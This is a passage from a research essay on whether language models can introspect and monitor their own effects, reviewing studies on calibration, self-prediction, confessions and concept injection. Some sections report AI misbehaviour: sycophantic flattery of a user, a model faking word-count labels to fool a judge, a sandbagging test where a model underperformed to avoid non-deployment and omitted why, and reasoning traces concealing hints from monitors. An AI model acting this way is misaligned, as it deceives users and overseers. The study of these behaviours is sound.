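The therapist in the first section who felt an urge to smooth things over, and held it back, was introspecting. Katz instead relied on what his client said and did to recognise that the client kept coming back for reassurance. A colleague with recordings of the sessions could have drawn the same conclusion, and supervisors routinely work this way. The questionnaires used to detect failing therapies also gave therapists no information about their own minds.

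A chatbot that noticed its effect on Tom by rereading the transcript would be doing what Katz did. Under Lindsey's internality condition, this would not show introspective awareness. Lindsey gives the similar example of a model that infers from its own strange replies that someone has talked it out of its safety rules. He calls this ability "important and useful in practice" but does not count it as introspective awareness.

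Song and colleagues say that self-monitoring of this kind is no different in practice from using an external evaluator. They mean it as a criticism, because researchers hoped introspection would reveal things that outsiders can't find out. The criticism hardly matters for Tom, because an outside evaluator who read the conversation and spoke up in time would help him a great deal.

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Zakharova argues that language models don't introspect, for reasons that go beyond any of the four definitions. She says they have no lasting self to do the introspecting and that they judge themselves from public text. She imagines a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then guesses from its style whether they had felt anxious at the time. They could make the same guess about a paragraph someone else wrote, whereas a hungry person can't sensibly wonder whether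 the hunger is someone else's. But Zakharova objects to the looser definitions because they describe functional self-monitoring, which she finds in many systems that clearly don't introspect. Even if her argument is right, it doesn't rule out this practical ability in language models.

The therapist claim therefore fails if the argument is that models cannot introspect and so cannot notice the harm they do. Assessing one's effect on other people depends mostly on evidence outside oneself.

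Introspection would still help, because the transcript shows that the model flattered Tom but not why. A model with real access to its internal states might notice a tendency to flatter before writing anything. When rereading its reply, a model that mistook Tom's sleeplessness for excitement may well make the same mistake again. It uses the same parameters both times, so a second reader with different habits might be safer.

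Reading a conversation well is also much harder than setting off an alarm. The model has to treat gratitude as a possible symptom and connect a remark about sleep with its own encouragement several messages earlier. Mozer and colleagues expect this kind of tracking to go wrong. A text chatbot is also limited to what is in its context, so it cannot see a client grip the chair. If Katz's client opened a new chat each time he wanted to hear that he had been right to leave, and the product kept no memory of earlier chats, the context would contain only one reasonable question. The model would miss the pattern, as would a therapist who met him each day with no notes or memory of earlier sessions.

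## Tests of what models know about themselves

A language model's design makes self-monitoring possible, but only tests can show how much models monitor themselves. The simplest tests need no access to a model's activations. Researchers ask a model how likely it is to be right, how it would behave or why it made a choice, then compare its reply with what it does.

### Confidence in an answer

Much of this research follows *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which asked models how likely their answers were to be right, in some tests before they had answered. The larger models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. When they gave an answer an 80 per cent chance of being right, it was right about 80 per cent of the time. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same study found mixed but generally positive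 evidence that a model predicts its own knowledge better than another model can. The models tested are now several generations old, and calibration is only part of what a user needs.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. Model A reports 90 per cent confidence in every answer and gets 90 per cent of them right. Model B gets 80 per cent right, but it reports 95 per cent confidence when it is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 88 per cent, so it is overconfident and less calibrated than Model A.

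Suppose each model answers 100 questions and a user has time to check 20 of the answers. Model A has made 10 mistakes, but its ratings are unrelated to which answers are wrong, so the user will find about two of them. Model B has made 20 mistakes, all in the 20 answers it rated lowest, so the user will find every mistake by checking those answers.

Psychologists call what Model B has metacognitive sensitivity. It is hard to measure fairly, because confidence ratings tend to look more informative when the task itself is easier. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend a correction that psychologists already use. It starts with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells two things apart, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews:

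d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of favourable reviews that the model calls favourable, and F is the share of unfavourable ones that it calls favourable. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If H is 84 per cent and F is 16 per cent, the distances are about +1 and −1, and d′, the difference between them, is about 2.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the ratings reflect all the information the model had. A model with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.3 has a ratio of 0.65, so its ratings reflect only some of that information.

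Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. All three models could tell to a useful degree which of their answers to doubt. They scored about 0.65 to 0.90 on a ratio where an ideal judge with the same information would score 1. Servajean and Servajean take no position on whether this ability is real self-monitoring or an imitation of it.

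The ratio works only for tasks with two possible answers. For open questions, Cacioli instead calculates how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness the model's confidence removes:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Here H(correct) is the total uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I(correct; confidence) is the part that knowing the model's confidence removes. Cacioli measured the confidence of four small open models from the probabilities they gave their own tokens. On a set of trivia questions, knowing the confidence removed between 15 and 30 per cent of the uncertainty. The most accurate of the four, Gemma-2, had the least informative confidence.

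These results depend heavily on how researchers mark the answers. Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that, without exception, the models' confidence became less informative as their accuracy rose. A comparison with human markers then showed that the scoring program had missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers because it failed to recognise answers inside longer sentences. After the correction, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

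The way a model expresses its confidence also affects how informative that confidence is. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which more than 75 per cent of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. They also report meta-d′/d′ ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 in studies that used token probabilities, compared with 0.62 to 0.92 in studies that used stated ratings. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models have more information about their own reliability than their stated ratings convey.

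Developers may be partly responsible for this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that the most widely used tests measure only accuracy, so a model scores higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know". As long as developers aim for high scores on those tests, models will keep learning to guess.

Another weakness matters more for a long conversation. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which models were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how well they had done. A chatbot with this weakness could start out reasonably confident in its advice and fail to become less confident as the advice went wrong.

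### Acting on confidence without stating it

A model might learn to produce sensible confidence ratings without ever using them. Ackerman, whose work Liu and colleagues summarise, therefore tested models without asking for ratings, an approach borrowed from research on animals, which can't rate their confidence in words. The models played games in which they did better if they used what they knew about their own knowledge. They could sometimes act on their confidence about factual and reasoning questions, and could sometimes anticipate the answer they were going to give.

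Servajean and Servajean tested something similar by telling models that one of the two possible answers would be very risky if wrong. In most cases the models became less likely to give that answer, and GPT-5 did so on every task. This is control in Nelson and Narens's sense, since the models changed what they did to suit the risk. But the prompt had pointed out the risk, whereas Tom needs a chatbot that recognises the stakes of his café plan when he mentions in passing that he hasn't told his wife.

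In other cases, monitoring often doesn't lead to control. Liu and colleagues report that models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but often don't change their approach when they predict failure.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Good confidence ratings don't require privileged access, since an outsider might also recognise that a question is hard. Binder and colleagues therefore tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same evidence.

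Researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of facts about how it would respond to various prompts. A typical question gave the opening of a sentence and asked for the second character of the model's continuation. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number of facts about Llama. On sets of prompts that neither model had seen in training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time.

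GPT-4o was the more capable model, so ability can't explain Llama's advantage in predicting itself. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving at about 35 per cent accuracy. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it (49.4 per cent against 36.6 per cent).

In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Although they gave it no information about how its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour more often (35.4 per cent) than its old behaviour (21.7 per cent).

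Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute in its middle layers that it would write "Fuji", then use later layers to pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or even the length of a reply, better than always guessing the most common answer would.

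The models also had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour in the test closest to Tom's problem. Binder and colleagues examined whether a model could predict if it would abandon its answer when a user said "Are you sure?" Llama learned to predict its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, but GPT-4o learned to predict Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

A model's advantage over an outsider may also come from differences in the two models' training data and design, which could make each a poor guide to the other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included pairs of nearly identical models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

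They used pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured each model's preference in two ways. One was the difference between the log probabilities that the model gave the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure, ΔMeta, came from asking the model which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

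There was no such effect across 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The more similar two models were, the more closely one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no more closely than that similarity would predict. Most of the models did well by both measures, so they had understood the question. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, had the same result.

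The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Binder's models predicted their own outputs poorly until the researchers trained them to do it, and Song, Mahowald and Hu gave their models no such training. Together, the studies suggest that models can learn some privileged access for short, simple outputs but don't reliably have it without that training.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, which covered misuse of tools, lying under pressure, giving way to users and other conduct. They then asked each model how often it would behave in these ways in different situations, and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern, and 0 would mean no relation.

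| How Blandfort and Pawar predicted a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
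| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models seem to have drawn on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and what its peers had done was the best predictor. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better at describing themselves than much smaller models, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

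Some of the tests measured little that was specific to any one model. For instance, models largely agree on which school subjects are hard. But on some tests of how models act as agents, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, and models still predicted their own behavior poorly. Prediction was hard on those tests for another reason, because a model saw only the opening of what could become a long interaction.

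Putting "you" in the question changed the answers in one respect. When a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. Walfish and colleagues found a similar bias in a survey of clinicians, none of whom ranked their own skill below average.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a possible reason their results differ from Binder's. A model computes the second letter of its answer in the same pass that produces the answer, so training can teach it to report that letter. A tendency to flatter people exists only across many conversations, so no single pass contains it. When they trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour, the models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the gains did not extend far beyond it. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so each model was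 partly describing how it had behaved before.

If they are right, asking a chatbot whether it tends to encourage people too much will reveal little about that chatbot. Tom would learn more by asking it about the conversation they have just had, which is in its context.

### Describing habits and reasons

Models do better at describing some habits that researchers have deliberately given them. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The examples never used words like "risk-seeking", but the models could then accurately describe themselves as risk-seeking or cautious. Models trained to write insecure code could also report that their code was insecure.

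Plunkett and colleagues made the test more demanding by asking for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one type according to five random weights between −100 and +100. A character called Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. He might give ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and would then prefer a small flat with high ceilings. He picks the option with the higher total:

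ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Each ω is a weight and each o is the option's score on that feature. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 of each character's choices and never saw the weights. The researchers used the models' later choices to work out which weights the models were using, and asked them in separate conversations to state those weights.

The correlation between the stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have looked back at their choices, because the choices were not in the context. Practice at stating the weights of some characters raised the correlations for other characters to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues report that this practice also improved the models' descriptions of preferences they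 had before any of this training.

This is the best evidence from questions and answers alone that a model can report something about how it decides, but it isn't conclusive evidence of introspection. Training on risky choices may separately change how a model behaves and how it describes itself, making the description accurate without any introspection. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for Betley's results and take no position on whether their own models introspect.

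Models also sometimes admit to traits they were not trained to have. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four such traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent. Some of Llama's admissions could be true, since language models do invent citations without special training. But the gap between models suggests that the tendency to confess varies a good deal, and an admission is useful only if the model would not have made it without having the trait.

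People are not always good at explaining themselves either. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory that an onlooker could have given just as well. Blandfort and Pawar's models did something similar when they described AI assistants in general.

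Researchers have run similar experiments on the reasoning that models write out. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Newer models that write a reasoning trace are better at reporting what influenced their answers, but they still often leave it out. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the same questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

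A model that leaves a hint out of its trace may still have been able to report it. The model writes the trace to reach an answer, and may not need to record everything that influenced it. But anyone who reads a trace to find out why a chatbot praised Tom's café should still expect it to be incomplete.

Some newer models may be able to report how much weight they gave different factors in a choice about as accurately as people do. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5 and other leading models did this, but earlier models such as GPT-4o could not. Plunkett's results with GPT-4o were better, but most concerned preferences the researchers had just instilled.

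### Training models to admit failure

A model that can recognise a mistake may still not mention it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues studied this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), using an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5 − 2. They took a small model that had learned to report failed attempts, then trained it further, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated this second stage 20 times.

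The 20 resulting models were about equally good at the puzzle, solving between 34 and 49 per cent, but the share of failures they reported ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's calculations were enough to change the result of training. In one set of runs that differed only in rounding, the share of failures reported ranged from 19 to 85 per cent.

Feng and colleagues found that checking the answer, starting a report and completing the admission could each fail separately, so a model that didn't report a mistake may still have noticed it. In the main version of the task, inserting the paragraph break that normally came before a report made models admit failure more often. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make their reporting more consistent.

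They also trained models to use a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined its use, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across training runs. When the rule tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. The experiments used mostly small models, but they suggest that developers who want a model to admit mistakes should train for it explicitly.

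OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" when a system message requests one after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate model scored the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation could not lower the reward for the original answer, which reduced the incentive to hide it.

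In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. These labels could fool an automatic judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. This percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9 per cent if it broke them in half of all cases, and 44 per cent if it broke them in a tenth.

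In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed this up by comparing confessions from a somewhat improved version before and after training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed to meet a specific requirement. Training made little difference to its confessions about good behavior, because it rarely accused itself falsely even beforehand.

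The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In the test, the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. After training, the model seemed to confess less fully. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, left out the reason, which was to stay under the limit. The test can't show whether the model was hiding the reason or had no access to it.

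Barak and colleagues expect confessions to work because telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a convincing lie. A model that cheated on a programming test can point to the line where it cheated, which a judge can easily check. The argument is weaker when the model reports that nothing went wrong, because the judge then has to look for every possible fault in the answer. That may be as hard as judging the answer without a confession.

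They also compared how useful confessions and reasoning traces were to a second system that monitors the model. The monitor was often worse at detecting the influence of a hint or bias when it had the confession than when it had the trace, although the confession helped in some cases. Traces are incomplete too, but they can contain clues that a model leaves out of a formal report.

A confessing model may have one advantage over an outside judge because it has access to the stored results of its own earlier processing. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether this access helps, but they proposed comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers. This would test privileged access on behaviour that matters.

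According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were unclear or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is the most serious limitation for Tom, because a chatbot that took his sleeplessness for excitement could honestly report that it had given him the support he asked for. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the problems it is asked to consider and still miss those nobody thought to ask about.

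## Experiments that change a model's internal states

When a model outputs "I was trying to please you", nobody can check whether the statement is true, because nobody knows what internal state the model was in. Since 2025, researchers have worked around this problem with concept injection, in which they put a known state into the model and compare its report with that state.

### How concept injection works

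Lindsey set the pattern for the method with a study of Claude models. Suppose he wants a model to have bread on its mind. He asks it to "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. He does the same with many other words and subtracts their average from the recording for bread. Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out, which leaves a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for bread in particular:

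v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

He then starts a new conversation that has nothing to do with bread. While the model processes it, he adds the vector to the activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + α · v(bread)

Here h is the model's normal activation, h′ is the altered one, and α sets the strength of the injection. The injection doesn't change the text of the conversation, so someone reading it would find no reference to bread.

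In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials but not others. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On control trials he injected nothing, so the right answer was no. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection, named the concept and stayed coherent. The model also had to report the injection before writing the concept's name, so that it could not infer the answer from its own text.

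### What the Claude models noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models in the study, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. This rate is low but not due to chance, since none of the released models reported an injection in 100 control trials. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked better than other kinds.

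When the injection was weak, the model usually failed to detect it. When it was very strong, the model began to ramble about the injected concept. Sometimes the model denied an injection that had plainly affected its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In one trial the model began to deny an injection, wrote that its state "feels like my typical amphitheaters – wait, that's odd", and then correctly reported the injected word. Lindsey doesn't count this as introspective awareness, since the model could have inferred the injection from its own sentence. But for someone who wants a chatbot to catch its own mistakes, it is one of the more encouraging results in the study, because the model spotted the out-of-place word and changed course within the same reply.

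The models needed a good deal of help to achieve these results. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injecting a concept raised Opus 4.1's share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the particular concept.

He also checked whether the model was claiming to detect injections only as an excuse to talk about the word. In this version, the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate was almost unchanged, at 18 per cent of 50 trials.

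A second experiment tested whether models confuse an injected concept with something they have read. Lindsey gave a model a sentence and injected the concept of an unrelated word while the model read it. He then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence exactly. All the models did both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, because the middle and later layers of a model are known to hold more abstract information than the raw text. Performance fell substantially when he removed the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt.

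Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. He told them to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The match was closer when he told them to think about aquariums than when he told them not to, but even when told not to, their activations usually matched that vector more closely than those for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling them to think about it. In Opus 4.1 the pattern had faded by the final layer, so the model could represent aquariums without writing about them.

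This shows some control over internal states, but the models were following a person's instruction. The experiment did not require them to notice a state and then decide to change it. Lindsey suspects that the models were reusing a mechanism for staying on a requested topic.

### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to agree with whatever it is asked. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that this explained all the apparent yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They measured logits, the raw scores behind a model's token probabilities. Their measure was how far an injection moved the model from "no" towards "yes":

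Δ = [logit(yes) − logit(no)] with the injection − [logit(yes) − logit(no)] without it

When researchers made a strong injection at the first layer and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought, the shift Δ was 3.19. Judged by the direction of such shifts, the model seemed to be 97.3 per cent accurate. But Δ was almost the same, 3.22, when they made the same injection and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999.

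This bias doesn't explain Lindsey's result, because he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions during injections and found no rise in "yes" answers. Larger open models fall in between. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found little bias on plain factual questions, but more on questions that resembled the experiment. At one setting, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

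At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where it reported its own injections more often than it answered yes to any control question. The effect is still present at those layers, but much of the apparent detection at other layers may be bias.

Hahami and colleagues avoided the problem by asking where the injection was. They showed Llama ten short sentences, injected a vector while the model processed one of them, and asked which one. A general push towards "yes" does not help the model answer this question. It chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. When they injected vectors into two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance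 when they injected at later layers instead of an early one.

Zou and colleagues made the test stricter by adding "none" as a possible answer and scoring only the first token of the reply. Three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters identified the correct position out of ten in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average. They were less reliable when their internal states had not been changed. The Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 63 per cent of these trials, and in 13 per cent when the answer labels were digits in a random order.

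### How much a correct location shows

Identifying the altered sentence may be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a nine-sentence version of the test on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training. The researchers compared the model's answers with those of a probe, a simple classifier they trained to find the altered sentence from the model's activations.

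| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe could therefore easily find the information in the activations long before the model could report it. Even before any training, with random parameters, the probe found the right sentence 37.2 per cent of the time. The network's architecture carries traces of an injection forward even if the network has learned nothing. Learning to read those traces is an achievement, but a much smaller one than learning to inspect one's own reasoning.

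These injections were also four times the size of a typical activation. The finished model's score fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues injected at the seventh layer instead of the first.

Models can sometimes locate disturbances that have no meaning. Rubin and colleagues describe work by Fornasiere and others in which models learned, during their initial training on text, to locate random noise and dropout, which switches off some activations at random. In Rubin and colleagues' own test at the seventh layer, the model located random vectors 32.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent for vectors representing a concept. But Zou and colleagues found that their models scored below chance on random vectors, and in Lindsey's yes-or-no test Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 of 100, even when they were unusually strong. Whether a model notices meaningless noise appears to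 depend on the model, the task and the strength of the disturbance.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both reported an injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that noticing and naming are separate abilities, and that models are much better at noticing. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection 53.9 per cent of the time, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. Neither Qwen nor Llama reported an injection when there was none.

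Qwen said "apple" in 74.8 per cent of the 4,733 cases where it named a wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the models were wrong, they guessed common, concrete and pleasant things whatever the injected concept was. If they had partial access to that concept, we would expect their mistakes to be related to it, perhaps "cake" for bread.

Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, it may not be introspecting, because the injection itself makes the model more likely to say that word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, Qwen still reported injections almost as often. But if the injection had been at a later layer, Qwen named the concept much less often. Correct names also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones. Qwen seems to have noticed a disturbance at once and guessed "apple", unless the continuing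 injection pushed it towards the right word first. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

*Latent Introspection* offers some evidence on the other side. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injection before asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B which of nine numbered concepts had been injected. Near the end of the network, the model's scores for the nine numbers identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". With the best prompt, the scores carried 1.66 bits of information about which concept had been injected, out of a possible log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

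So information about the concept survives in the model's stored results. Lederman and Mahowald accept this, but argue that an earlier injection could make a word more likely without the model recognising the injection. The disagreement is about what counts as recognition, which a list of nine options doesn't settle.

Detecting that something is wrong would still help a model monitor itself, even if it couldn't identify the problem. For example, a chatbot could stop and reread the conversation. But if the user then asked what was wrong, the chatbot's explanation might only be a guess, like "apple" in the experiment.

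### Injections and misleading prompts

In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials, so the answers can't show which of the two a model is detecting. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

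When the only choices were an injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did roughly what Claude had done, rarely reporting an injection on normal trials and often reporting one on injection trials. But they also labelled many of the gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then added "the text manipulated you" as a third choice. Llama still tended to say that someone had altered its activations, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B mostly passed the first version but also failed the second.

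The results suggest that these models react to oddness in general, but they don't rule out self-monitoring, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A model could detect a change in its state without identifying the cause, just as a person can know that they are anxious without knowing whether the cause is bad news or too much coffee.

It may even be useful that the models confuse the two. The chatbot Tom is using to plan his board-game café can be pushed off course by text, mostly his own enthusiasm and the chatbot's earlier praise, rather than by injected vectors. A model that detected this influence would have noticed something important, even if it was wrong about the source. But the gaslight prompts were far cruder than Tom's enthusiasm, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would notice the pressure in an ordinary conversation.

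### Predicting labels taken from activations

Researchers have also tested self-knowledge without altering a model. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who gave Llama 3.1 8B short first-person sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They recorded the model's activations for each sentence and measured how far those activations pointed in a chosen direction. They split these measurements into two groups and labeled each sentence by its group. The model then saw a series of labeled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one.

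The model did better than chance. Since the labels came from its own activations, Ji-An and colleagues concluded that it could monitor them.

The labels, however, may also be predictable from the sentences. Ji-An and colleagues found one of their directions by training a classifier to separate ethical from unethical behaviour. A model could therefore succeed by working out that one label went with bad behaviour, as any reader could. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. This still produced a direction in the model's activations, but it no longer matched anything in the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

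Ji-An and colleagues had found other directions without ethical labels, by identifying the main ways the activations varied. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the model's layers process them. The classifiers had no access to the model's later activations, but they predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

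They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). In that study, models predicted whether they would rely more on what they had learned in training (for example, that Paris is the capital of France) or on a false statement in the prompt. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models at this prediction.

These results don't prove that the models lack access to their activations, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a limited number of examples. But the tasks aren't evidence of privileged access if an outsider who sees only the input does just as well.

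### What happens inside the model

Better evidence comes from tracing how a model arrives at its report. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, did this for Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They found that the model's default answer is "no", and that certain components in its later layers, which they call gates, push it towards that answer. An injection activates a very large number of components in earlier layers, each of which responds weakly to a particular kind of disturbance. Together these weaken the gates, which lets the model say "yes".

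To test whether the gates mattered, the researchers repeated the injection but reset the leading gates to the values they would have had without it. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

They also tested whether detection could be explained entirely by some vectors happening to point towards "yes". If so, the model could not detect both a vector and its exact opposite. But for 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, it detected both the vector from one concept to the other and the reverse. Naming the concept relied on mostly different parts of the model from detecting it, in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

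Zou and colleagues found a similar division between attention heads in their smaller models. One group of heads influenced whether the model reported a change, while one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. When the researchers redirected these later heads to a different position, the models often reported that position instead.

Macar and colleagues followed OLMo 3.1 32B through its training to find where the ability to detect injections comes from. After its initial training on text, and again after training on example replies, the model reported injections about as often, or more often, when there were none. It could first tell the difference after direct preference optimisation, in which developers show a model pairs of replies and train it to favour the better one. The ability didn't appear when the researchers trained the model on only the better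 reply of each pair. No one had taught the model about injections, so comparing good and bad replies seems to have produced the ability as a side effect.

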